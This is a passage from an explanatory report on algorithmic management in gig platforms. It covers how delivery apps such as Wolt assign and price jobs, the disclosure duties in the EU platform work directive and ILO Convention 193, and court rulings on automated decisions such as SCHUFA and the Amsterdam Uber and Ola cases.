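# Which gig-platform practices count as algorithmic management, and which firms must disclose them

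## How gig platforms manage work through software, and why laws ask them to disclose it

Gig platforms are firms that use an app or website to organise paid work by individuals, such as delivering meals, driving passengers or cleaning flats. Lawyers call them digital labour platforms. A gig worker is anyone who gets paid jobs through one, as an employee or a self-employed contractor. Software does much of what a manager would do in another business. It assigns and prices jobs, monitors and evaluates the work, and rewards or sanctions workers. This is usually called algorithmic management. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Algorithmic management has spread from food delivery and ride-hailing to cleaning, care work and translation.

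Laws increasingly require platforms to explain this software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or the EU directive, requires platforms to tell workers, their representatives and, on request, national authorities which automated systems they use and what those systems take into account. It also presumes that a gig worker is an employee where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, but just before the deadline only three of the 27 had done so.

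The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, on 12 June 2026. It is the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). It binds only the countries that ratify it and comes into force twelve months after the second ratification.

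### The course of a delivery job

Wolt, a Finnish delivery company owned by the American firm DoorDash, has published an unusually full account of its software. Most of this section draws on that report, *Algorithmic Transparency*, which covers Wolt's operations as of February 2024. Examples from other platforms illustrate the steps that Wolt says it doesn't use.

Before the customer orders, software predicts a delivery time from the distance, the ratio of deliveries under way to couriers at work, recent delivery times in the city and the weather. Once the customer pays, a second estimate adds the restaurant's preparation time and the courier's likely travel time, and the customer sees it as a countdown. Wolt says that couriers do not have to meet this estimate.

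Next, software chooses a courier. Wolt lists four factors: the courier's availability, location, vehicle, and any special capability, such as handling cash or pharmacy orders. According to its current transparency page, Wolt aims to keep down the total distance and time of all deliveries while still meeting the delivery estimates. The courier closest to the restaurant will therefore not always get the order.

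The software sends each offer to one courier at a time. The offer shows the restaurant, the pick-up and drop-off points, the estimated distance and the minimum pay. If the courier doesn't respond within 30 to 60 seconds, depending on the country, the software counts this as a refusal and sends the offer to another courier.

By then, software has also set the courier's pay. Wolt starts with the distance to the restaurant and from there to the customer, and may adjust the pay for weather, order size, hard-to-reach places, or a shortage of couriers at that hour. The pay is not directly linked to the customer's delivery fee.

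Many platforms offer a bonus when they need more people on the road. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes how DoorDash's system sets the extra pay using predictions of supply, demand and how much the money would improve delivery quality.

Software shapes much of a courier's route, even if the courier picks the streets. It determines whether two orders are bundled into one trip, and at Wolt it estimates the distance the courier will be paid for. During the trip, the app reports the courier's location and logs when the courier arrives at and leaves the restaurant. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* adds that platforms track how quickly workers accept requests and how customers rate them.

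Platforms differ in how they use those ratings. Wolt says it doesn't use ratings or performance measures when offering jobs. According to the Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, inspectors from Italy's data protection authority found that Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery platform in Italy, scored its riders and used the scores to rank them for booking time slots. Riders with low scores chose later, from the slots that remained.

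After a delivery, the platform pays the courier and keeps the account open for the next offer unless something has gone wrong. Software is often involved at this stage too. Wolt can ask a courier for a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the courier's identity document. Foodinho sent an automatic message to riders whose profiles it suspended, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of a later Italian decision.

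### What the courier sees and what only the platform knows

At the end of this job, the courier knows what the offer said, how long the trip took and what it paid. The platform also knows which other couriers could have had the job, how much each factor contributed to the price, what the customer paid, and whether and how the delivery changed the courier's standing.

Publishing a list of factors closes only part of this gap. ETUC's *Request for Documents and Data* (2025), a letter to Wolt Slovenia on the European Trade Union Confederation's website, asks dozens of questions that Wolt's published account leaves open. They include how much each factor weighs, whether two couriers with the same type of vehicle, waiting in the same place, would get exactly the same offer for the same job, and whether Wolt tests pay changes on selected groups of couriers. The questions are not findings, and the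 answers may be innocent. But couriers cannot work out the answers themselves, because their phones show only their own offers.

The most obvious harm is to workers' earnings. Human Rights Watch's *US major companies violate gig workers rights* (2025) examined seven American platforms and found that six of them calculate pay with opaque algorithms that change often. Workers on those six platforms struggle to plan their schedules or their income. A courier who cannot tell why Tuesday paid better than Wednesday has no good way to decide whether to work next Tuesday, or whether to switch to a competitor.

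Customers also lack information, and couriers get blamed as a result. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Becomes Judgment*, interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers of Chinese food delivery platforms. The customers could follow a dot on a map and a countdown, but they could not see a slow kitchen or a second order in the same bag, and they tended to read a stationary dot as laziness. Knowing this, the couriers sometimes chose a route that would look right on the map over a quicker one. Forty interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show how a delay caused by the platform's software can lead to a complaint against the courier, while the platform holds the records that would explain the delay.

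Missing information also makes decisions hard to contest. Foodinho's privacy notice did not mention the scoring, so riders had no reason to suspect that they had a score to challenge. The Garante fined the company €2.6 million in 2021, partly for this omission and partly because riders had no adequate way to have a person review an automated decision.

Mistakes in such decisions do not seem rare. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from one state, so the exact shares matter less than how common reversals were.

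Workers also need to know the rule a system applies to bring a discrimination claim. In 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A rider who sees only that good shifts have become scarce has no case until someone can explain how the system treats absences.

The gap also matters for proving employment status, which probably involves the most money because holiday pay, sick pay and pension contributions often depend on it. Courts usually ask how far the firm controls the work, and on a platform much of that control runs through software, so it can be hard to prove. On 24 February 2026, Norway's Borgarting Court of Appeal reversed a lower court and ruled that three Wolt couriers were independent contractors. One of its reasons was that couriers could turn down jobs without harming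 their chances of later ones, according to *Norway* (2026), an entry in the platform-work database of the EU agency Eurofound.

The allocation software determines whether refusing an offer affects the offers a courier gets later. Wolt has publicly said that refusals have no effect, and the ruling is consistent with that. To prove otherwise, a courier would need evidence that only Wolt holds.

Under the EU directive, once facts indicate direction and control, the platform must prove that the worker is not an employee, and courts can order it to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential material. The stated reason for putting the burden of proof on platforms is that they have a complete overview of the facts, especially of their own algorithms.

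### Who receives the information, and how much

"Disclose the algorithm" can mean very different things. Disclosure varies by depth, meaning how much the platform reveals, and by recipient.

The least a platform can disclose is that a system exists, for example, that software allocates orders. Convention 193 requires slightly more. Platforms must tell workers that they use automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions, and how far this affects working conditions or access to work. The article that sets this duty does not require platforms to name the factors the systems use.

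The EU directive requires a more detailed disclosure for automated decisions, covering the main parameters, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result. A platform would have to reveal, for example, whether distance counts for more than waiting time and whether refusing jobs counts at all, but it would not have to publish the equation. According to *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026), the legal literature takes this kind of disclosure to cover parameters and logic, not formulas.

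The deepest level of disclosure is the underlying data, which lets someone check whether the system works as the platform says. Wolt's *Subject Access Request* page lists the files a courier can obtain under data protection law: locations, pick-up times, login records and the total paid for each delivery. One courier's file shows the pay for a job, but not how it was calculated or what other couriers were offered. Workers could learn more by pooling their files. The EU directive makes that easier by letting them have the personal data their work generates, including ratings, sent directly to a third party.

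A courier on a first shift needs a page of plain language, while a union's technical expert needs the full documentation. The two laws divide the information as follows.

| Recipient | EU directive | Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Systems in use, main factors and their relative importance, in concise form by the first working day; full detail on request | Use of automated systems and their effect on working conditions or access to work, before the engagement begins |
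| Workers' representatives | The same matters in full detail, before the platform uses a system or makes changes that affect working conditions | The same information as workers |
| Authority | The same matters in full detail, on request | No mention in the article on disclosure |
| Public | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

Publication is therefore voluntary under both texts. Wolt announced the fourth edition of its public report in *Four years of transparency* in October 2025. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), a study based on interviews with drivers and on their Reddit posts, argues that policymakers should call on ride-hailing companies to publish such reports regularly. Journalists, researchers and people choosing between platforms could all use them, but when reports are voluntary, the company chooses what to include.

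Platforms have two serious arguments against detailed disclosure. The first is commercial secrecy, and Convention 193 itself requires governments to protect platforms' sensitive information. The second is that workers will exploit any rule they understand. Wang and Fielbaum cite research on drivers who did this by logging off together to push up surge prices, the higher fares that apply when cars are scarce.

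Their own simulation suggests that the danger depends on the rule. It modelled 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan, each a language model trying to maximise its net income, and studied their responses to the offers that platforms send to move idle drivers to other areas. Drivers who were not shown the rules declined about 80% of these offers, while those shown the rules in the detail that the EU directive requires declined about 25%. Disclosure cost the platform 3.7% of its profit when it sent drivers to places where it had just lost customers, and nothing when it planned the moves from a demand forecast. Unlike real drivers, the simulated ones read every word and cared only about money, so the percentages should not be taken as predictions. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a platform must lose profit when its drivers understand the rules.

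### The practice test and the firm test

Any disclosure law needs criteria for which practices trigger the duty to disclose (the practice test) and which firms owe it (the firm test). The two tests are easy to confuse because familiar cases, such as a food delivery app that prices and assigns every job by software, pass both.

A supermarket chain might use software to decide which of its own cashiers work on Saturday, deduct breaks from their recorded hours and flag who qualifies for a bonus. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), employers in retail, healthcare and many other industries increasingly use such systems. The chain would be using algorithmic management in the ordinary sense of the term, and would easily meet a test based on practices.

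The EU directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it would not cover a grocery chain, whose customers do not request a job that the chain then organises an individual to do. A courier who delivers the chain's groceries through an app is entitled to learn the main factors behind each assignment. The chain's cashiers have no such right under the directive, though general data protection law may still help them. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* raises the same concern about Convention 193, that workers under comparable automated control can have different safeguards depending on whether they work through a platform.

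A disclosure law can also cover a firm without covering all of its practices. Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery platform, was the only one of the seven companies Human Rights Watch examined that pays a flat hourly rate, but it still assigns, supervises and dismisses workers by algorithm. Disclosure rules like those in the EU directive would clearly cover these algorithmic practices, but a fixed rate that no software adjusts would be much less likely to count as an automated decision.

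## How researchers and laws define algorithmic management

Researchers use "algorithmic management" to describe a way of running a workforce, so a vague definition does little harm. Disclosure laws need a more precise definition because it determines whether a firm must explain a particular practice, such as a weekend bonus, to a courier. The research came first, and the laws borrowed much of its vocabulary.

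### Research definitions

In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) use "algorithmic management" for software algorithms that take on managerial functions, together with the "surrounding institutional devices" that support those algorithms in practice. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, and read 128 forum posts by drivers and 132 items published by the two companies. They matched three features of the apps to three roles of a human manager: assigning passengers to drivers (making decisions), showing drivers a map of high-fare areas (passing on information), and tracking ratings and acceptance rates (evaluating staff).

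The phrase "institutional devices" extends the definition beyond code. For example, the companies occasionally guaranteed an hourly rate to drivers who accepted more than a set share of requests. Calculating that share is simple arithmetic, and the promotion gave drivers a reason to care about it. Pay gets less attention in the account, which describes surge pricing as information, a coloured map that draws drivers to busy areas, although it also raised their earnings. The account does not include the platform fee among managerial functions. Drivers kept 80% of every fare, with or without surge pricing, so no software had to decide the split.

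Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, studied Uber drivers through interviews and forum posts. Later writers usually cite the paper for five features of algorithmic management: constant tracking, constant evaluation, decisions made without human intervention, workers who deal with a "system" instead of people, and low transparency. These features describe driving for Uber well, but they would make a poor legal test. If the law required all five, a platform could fall outside the definition by explaining its software or by having an employee confirm each decision. It would then be exempt from any disclosure duty based on that definition.

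In a 2019 report quoted in P2P Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, Mateescu and Nguyen avoid the second problem by including "semi-automated" decisions. They also count customer ratings and automated "nudges", prompts that steer a worker without giving an order. In *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues later divided algorithmic management into matching and control, and their concept covers both. The division matters for disclosure because a platform may regard matching as a service to both sides of a market and only control as management.

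*Algorithms at Work*, a review by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), is the most influential account of algorithmic control. It starts from an older theory that employers get the effort they want by directing, evaluating and disciplining workers, and finds two ways that algorithms do each.

| Function | Mechanism | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Recommending | Uber prompted drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
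| Directing | Restricting | Food delivery apps showed workers only some of the available shifts and orders |
| Evaluating | Recording | Uber tracked each driver's cancelled trips and unaccepted requests |
| Evaluating | Rating | Care.com, a site for hiring carers, gave more prominence to those with high ratings and quick replies |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Upwork, a freelancing site, closed the accounts of people who kept bidding for projects without winning any |
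| Disciplining | Rewarding | Platforms gave instant rewards for desired behaviour and borrowed techniques from game design |

Kellogg and colleagues' review gives bonuses and badges, which Lee and colleagues treated as side matters, their own category. It has no such category for the price of a job, and it discusses surge pricing mainly as a way to move drivers around. The review defines algorithms broadly, as programmed procedures that turn input data into a desired output, so a simple formula qualifies. It adds that newer systems tend to be more opaque and more comprehensive than older ones, but the definition doesn't require either trait.

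Most researchers now use a shorter definition, "the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms", which *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, takes from the literature. The study distinguishes this from "algorithmic control", which usually refers more narrowly to monitoring and controlling workers. The short definition doesn't specify which functions are managerial, and authors differ on which ones they include. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, a study of Indian gig work, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) list matching, routing, pricing, rating and monitoring. They leave out bonuses and deactivation, although their interviews cover both. Many of the 16 workers they interviewed believed that human teams controlled the rules behind the app, so workers' impressions are a weak guide to whether software is managing them.

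The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has one of the broadest definitions of algorithmic management. It covers software, with or without artificial intelligence, that fully or partly automates tasks traditionally done by human managers. In the OECD's 2025 employer survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, about 90% of the American managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) cites the survey as evidence that the practice has spread around the world. The figures cover firms in general, not gig platforms, and don't measure how much management work the software does. By these figures, a disclosure law that used this definition without limiting which firms it covered would apply to most employers in five of the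 six countries.

### The two kinds of system in the EU directive

The EU directive has a chapter called "Algorithmic management" but does not define the term. Instead, Article 2(1)(h) and (i) define automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems, and the directive's duties apply to the use of those systems.

A monitoring system is one that a platform uses to monitor, supervise or evaluate gig workers electronically, or that supports those tasks. The definition covers workers' performance and "activities carried out within the work environment", so it includes a location tracker that runs while a courier waits for an order. It applies regardless of the system's effect on workers, so a tracker counts even if nobody ever consults its records.

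A decision-making system is one used "to take or support, by electronic means" decisions that significantly affect gig workers.

- **Function.** The system must contribute to a decision about workers. Software that only predicts next week's demand does not qualify by itself, though it may once the forecast determines how many shifts the platform opens.
- **Electronic means.** The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or even algorithms. On its wording, a spreadsheet that sorts couriers by cancellations could qualify.
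- **Take or support.** A person may make the final decision. How much the software must contribute to count as support is a harder question, and courts have begun to answer it under data protection law.
- **Significantly affect.** The decision must matter enough to workers. The directive sets no threshold in money, hours or anything else.

The listed examples are decisions on recruitment, access to and organisation of assignments, earnings (including "the pricing of individual assignments"), safety and health, working time, training, promotion or its equivalent, and contractual status, including whether to restrict, suspend or close an account. The list is not exhaustive, because the words "in particular" introduce it.

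It does not mention incentives. Recital 8, in the preamble, does list "providing incentives" among the managerial functions that automated systems increasingly take over, along with pricing, scheduling, giving instructions, evaluating work and applying adverse treatment. But recitals only help courts to interpret a directive and cannot add a duty to it. The omission hardly matters for cash bonuses, which are part of a worker's earnings. Its effect on badges and status levels is less clear. If a higher level brings better jobs, it affects access to assignments and may also be the equivalent of a promotion. If it only adds a symbol to the worker's profile page, a platform could reasonably say that the effect is not significant. According to Wang and Fielbaum, Rao and colleagues (2025) analysed over a million forum posts and found incentive promotions among the rules that drivers most want disclosed,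 along with pricing, routing and dispatch.

It is also unclear whether every decision on a listed subject counts as significant. If so, any automated effect on pay is covered. If the list only shows where significant decisions usually occur, a platform may still argue that a given effect on pay is trivial. Suppose that software takes ten cents off each delivery in good weather. Each deduction is tiny, but the rule costs a courier who makes 20 deliveries a day, 230 days a year, €460 a year.

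The first reading seems better for pay, because the list includes the price of a single assignment, which is rarely a large sum. Recital 49 also suggests that small effects should be added together, since it refers to a worker's right to an explanation for "a set of decisions" as well as for one. The second reading is more plausible for vaguer subjects such as the "organisation" of assignments, because almost any change to the app would count under the first.

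It is also uncertain whether the directive's rules on algorithmic management cover systems that use no personal data. Neither definition requires a system to use such data. The monitoring definition mentions collecting it only as an example, and the decision-making definition does not mention it. But recital 19 describes both kinds of system as processing workers' personal data, and the rules extend to self-employed workers as a form of data protection. A platform with self-employed couriers could therefore argue that the rules do not cover a district-wide price multiplier calculated only from the weather and the number of orders. This argument looks weak because the definition contains no such exception, and once the multiplier sets the pay for a particular courier's job, the result is personal data about that courier.

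### What platforms must disclose under Article 9

Article 9 sets a different list of contents for each kind of system. For monitoring systems, a platform must disclose:

- that it uses such a system or is introducing one;
- the categories of data and actions that the system monitors, supervises or evaluates, including evaluation by customers;
- the aim of the monitoring and how the system carries it out;
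- who receives the personal data, including other companies in the same group.

For decision-making systems, it must disclose:

- that it uses such a system or is introducing one;
- the categories of decision that the system takes or supports;
- the categories of data and the main parameters that the system takes into account, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the decisions;
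- the grounds for restricting, suspending or closing an account, refusing payment, or changing a worker's contractual status, and for decisions with an equivalent or detrimental effect.

Only the second list includes parameters and their importance, so what a platform must disclose depends on which kind of system it runs. Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, scored its riders. As a monitoring system, the scoring would require Foodinho to name the categories of behaviour it recorded and the purpose. Because the scores also determined who could book time slots first, the company would have to explain how much each factor counted and how a rider's conduct affected the result. One piece of software can fall under both definitions, and the platform must then disclose both sets of information.

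Platforms must provide the information in writing, on paper or electronically, and in clear and plain language. Before a recruitment or selection procedure starts, job applicants are also entitled to a concise version that covers only the systems used in that procedure. Under recital 55, a platform has the same obligations whether it runs the software itself or an outside provider processes the data on its behalf.

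Article 9(1)(c) then adds a third item, "all categories of decision taken or supported by automated systems" that affect gig workers "in any manner", dropping the word "significantly". A platform could object that point (c) covers only the two defined kinds of system, because the opening sentence of Article 9 mentions no others. But that reading leaves point (c) with almost no purpose, because point (b) already requires platforms to disclose the categories of decision for defined decision-making systems. It also fits badly with Article 7(3), which applies Article 7's limits on processing personal data "in addition" to any automated system whose decisions affect workers "in any manner". This shows that the phrase describes a wider class.

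### What "significantly" still decides

Point (c) requires platforms to disclose only the categories of decision. For example, a platform's software might answer support messages from couriers with high acceptance rates first. If this does not significantly affect couriers, the platform must still list "order of replies to support messages" as a category of automated decision, but it does not have to reveal that acceptance rates count. If the effect is significant, perhaps because couriers lose paid time while they wait, the platform must disclose that it uses acceptance rates and how much weight it gives them.

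Several rules besides disclosure apply only to systems that meet the definitions. Under Article 11, workers can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports, and can ask the platform to review it. For serious decisions, such as closing an account, the platform must also give written reasons. Article 10 requires platforms to have people oversee the defined systems, with the power to override decisions, and to evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years. Articles 8 and 13, on data protection assessments and on consulting workers' representatives, also cover only the defined systems. By contrast, the data-processing limits in Article 7 and the health and safety duties in Article 12 extend to decisions that affect workers "in any manner".

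Significance can determine whether Article 9 applies at all. A firm is a digital labour platform under the directive only if it uses one of the two defined kinds of system. A firm that does not monitor anyone and automates only insignificant decisions is not a platform, so point (c) does not apply to it.

In practice, the platform first decides what is significant, and it has a reason to define the term narrowly. The list of categories under point (c) partly corrects for this by showing workers and unions where software is involved, which they might not otherwise know. They can then argue before an authority or a court that a decision on the list deserves the fuller account.

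### How to read "main parameters"

The natural reading of "parameters" in Article 9 is the factors that the system takes into account, such as distance or customer ratings. Engineers also use the word for the numerical values inside a model, but Article 9 can't mean those, since a machine-learning system may have millions of them and nobody could present them in plain language.

Rosin and Parviainen (2025), whose work Wang and Fielbaum summarise, compare the directive with three other EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation, the AI Act, and the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects businesses that sell through online platforms. They conclude that the directive gives wider transparency rights than any of the three, though these rights do not extend to formulas. When the directive was still a proposal, Veale and colleagues (2023) examined how to interpret and enforce its "main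 parameters" rule.

Even without a formula, "relative importance" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a platform ranks couriers for each order by subtracting one point for every 100 metres from the restaurant and adding ten points for every star of their average rating. In a city centre, where all available couriers are within 500 metres and have between 4.5 and 5 stars, distance and rating can each change a courier's score by up to five points. In a suburb, where couriers may be five kilometres away, distance can change it by up to 50 points and rating still by only five. A statement that distance and rating matter equally would therefore be true in the city centre but badly misleading in the suburb, although the platform uses the same rule in both.

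Article 9 requires the platform to explain how workers' data and behaviour influence decisions, which suggests that it should describe how each factor affects decisions in practice, with separate accounts where those effects differ greatly. On that reading, a list of factors alone, such as the four that Wolt publishes for its offers, would not be enough. Systems that learn from data make this harder because one factor's influence may depend on all the others, but a platform can still test how its results change when a courier's rating or acceptance rate changes.

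### Article 13 of Convention 193

Article 13 of Convention 193 covers automated systems, "based on algorithms or on similar methods", that monitor or evaluate work or "generate decisions relating to work". It doesn't require their effects to be significant or limit the decisions to listed subjects. Platforms must therefore disclose even systems with a small effect, and state how far the systems affect working conditions or access to work.

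Article 15 of the convention entitles workers to a written explanation, on request, of "significant decisions that adversely impact" their working arrangements and access to work. So a platform must tell workers about all the systems that Article 13 covers, but has to explain only the more serious decisions, and only after making them.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads Article 13 broadly, as covering systems that affect ratings, allocation, pay, discipline, surveillance, deactivation, visibility and access to tasks, for both employed and self-employed workers. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so his broad reading is unsurprising, but it fits the text well. Most of these subjects are plainly "decisions relating to work" or forms of monitoring and evaluation, and nothing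 in the article excludes the rest.

The campaign group Privacy International is less satisfied. In *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), it welcomes the convention as a major step forward but complains that some of the language on automated decisions "defaults to vague terms". De Stefano's assessment is compatible with this because it concerns which systems Article 13 covers, while the vague wording mostly weakens what a platform must reveal about them. A platform might claim to comply by telling couriers that software allocates orders and that this strongly affects their access to work, without telling them whether refusing an order counts against them. Countries that ratify the convention can require more, and will need to if they want useful disclosure.

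The verb "generate" is another weak point. De Stefano (2025), in *ILO Platform Workers Convention*, drafted an alternative text at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation. It covered "automated or semi-automated" systems that "take or support" decisions, whether or not a person helped operate them. Like the EU directive, it required a significant effect. The adopted Article 13 omits both the significance condition and the word "support".

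A platform could therefore argue that its software only makes suggestions, which a human dispatcher turns into decisions. The argument fails if the software scores workers, because Article 13 covers evaluation whatever the platform does with the result. It is stronger if the software proposes a price for each job for an employee to approve, and does not monitor or evaluate anyone. The EU directive would cover that software because it supports a decision on pay.

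### The definitions by element

The table covers the main definitions. "Effect" means the effect on workers that a practice must have before the definition applies.

| Definition | Function | Technology | Degree of automation | Effect | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Assigning, informing, evaluating | Software algorithms and the devices that support them | Software takes on a managerial function | No condition | Tracked data, such as ratings and acceptance rates |
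| Möhlmann and Zalmanson | Tracking, evaluating, deciding | Algorithms | Decisions without human intervention | No condition | Constant tracking of behaviour |
| Kellogg and colleagues | Directing, evaluating, disciplining | Any programmed procedure that turns data into an output | Full or partial | No condition | Wide range, from sensors to customer ratings |
| OECD | Tasks that managers traditionally carry out | Software, with or without AI | Full or partial | No condition | Not specified |
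| EU directive, monitoring systems | Monitoring, supervising, evaluating | Electronic means | Carries out or supports the function | No condition | Personal data, as an example only |
| EU directive, decision-making systems | Decisions on work, pay, status and similar subjects | Electronic means | Takes or supports decisions | Significant | Not specified |
| EU directive, Article 9(1)(c) | Any decision that affects gig workers | Automated systems | Takes or supports decisions | Any | Not specified |
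| Convention 193, Article 13 | Monitoring, evaluating, generating decisions on work | Algorithms or similar methods | Generates decisions; support not mentioned | No condition, but the platform must state the extent | Not specified |

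## When a decision counts as automated if people are involved

Platforms often involve an employee in decisions about workers, for example to check a file or approve a list of names. Whether the decision still counts as automated depends on the wording of the law. Data protection law covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, the EU directive covers decisions that software takes or supports, and Article 15 of Convention 193 covers decisions that software generates. The wording matters most when a platform suspends or closes an account, because staff are more likely to be involved in that decision than in pricing a single delivery, and the worker can lose all income from the app at once.

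### Four degrees of human involvement

At one extreme, software makes the decision alone. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers after detecting suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch data protection authority found that no person was meaningfully involved and fined Uber €825 million, according to the law firm Cripps.

Human sign-off means that a person confirms a result software has reached. Uber's fraud software flagged three drivers whose cases later reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Uber said that its staff had reviewed each case, but nobody had contacted the drivers before Uber closed their accounts.

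When software makes a recommendation, it flags a worker or proposes an outcome, and a person makes a real choice. Uber interviewed a fourth driver in the same litigation before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had probably played a real part in the decision.

At the other extreme, a person decides using software records. Suppose a restaurant complains that a courier kept a customer's meal. A manager opens the location log, sees that the courier rode straight home, phones to ask why, and suspends the account. The manager used the log as evidence, but no software singled out the courier or proposed a penalty.

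A platform can move between these positions without changing its software if it changes how much time employees have to review each flagged account. An employee who has an hour per account can make a choice, but one who has to clear 300 by the evening is probably just signing off on what the software flagged.

### The narrow test in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, so it covered gig platforms before the EU directive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. In effect, it bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent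 exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) adds a disclosure duty to the ban. Anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them, and can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked.

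Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a decision can still fall under it when a person is involved. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, describes this standard and a dispute about Article 15, which grants information about the logic of automated decisions "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. On one reading, "at least" allows a person to ask about other automated decisions too, including those that an employee made with software's help. Austria's data protection authority granted such a request in 2020. The Amsterdam court rejected that reading in 2023, relying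 on the English and French versions, although it accepted that the Dutch version could be read more widely.

Metikoš answers that the English and French versions are just as ambiguous, which seems right as a matter of grammar. The narrow reading has the practical advantage of giving the ban and the disclosure duty the same scope. But it also means that a worker who wants to know how a system works must first show that no person had a meaningful part in the decision, and the platform knows far more about that.

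In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a person covered by Article 15 is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form they can understand, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This right doesn't extend to the algorithm itself.

### How the SCHUFA judgment widened the test

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores how likely people are to pay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal the factors or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner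 of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

Under SCHUFA's argument, Article 22 would not have applied to the company that ran the software, because it made no decision, or to the lender, because it could say that its own staff had made the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU rejected the argument by taking the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. There must be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include calculating a score. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and this condition was met because the German court had found that a low score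 led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not provide one because it generally doesn't have the details. The judgment therefore applied the ban to credit scoring of this kind unless an exception applied, and left the German courts to decide whether national law provided a valid one.

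For gig work, the judgment places more emphasis on how heavily a decision relies on a score than on who takes the final step. Suppose a platform gives each courier a reliability score and managers decide whom to suspend. If they suspend nearly everyone who scores below 40, the score is in substance the decision, even though a manager signs each suspension. If they suspend only one in five of those couriers after reading their files, the score no longer plays the "determining role" that the court described.

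The court's reasoning may not fully apply to gig platforms. SCHUFA and the lenders were separate firms, and the court stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection "in circumstances such as those", involving three parties. A platform that scores its own couriers has all the information, so the argument about a gap is weaker. The broad meaning of "decision", however, does not depend on the number of firms. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published an opinion piece interpreting the judgment as extending Article 22 to certain partially automated decisions. That interpretation fits the judgment better than one limited to credit agencies, although it covers only decisions in which the person relies heavily on the software.

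### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom, but the companies' Dutch subsidiaries handled their data. In March 2021, the district court had ruled against the drivers on important points, but it ordered Ola to explain a fully automated system that penalised drivers and deducted money from their earnings. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

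One appeal concerned the four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then examined the case. Internal protocols required the team to look at facts beyond the software's output. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a Serbian law firm's account of the ruling, notes that Uber's privacy statement listed the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

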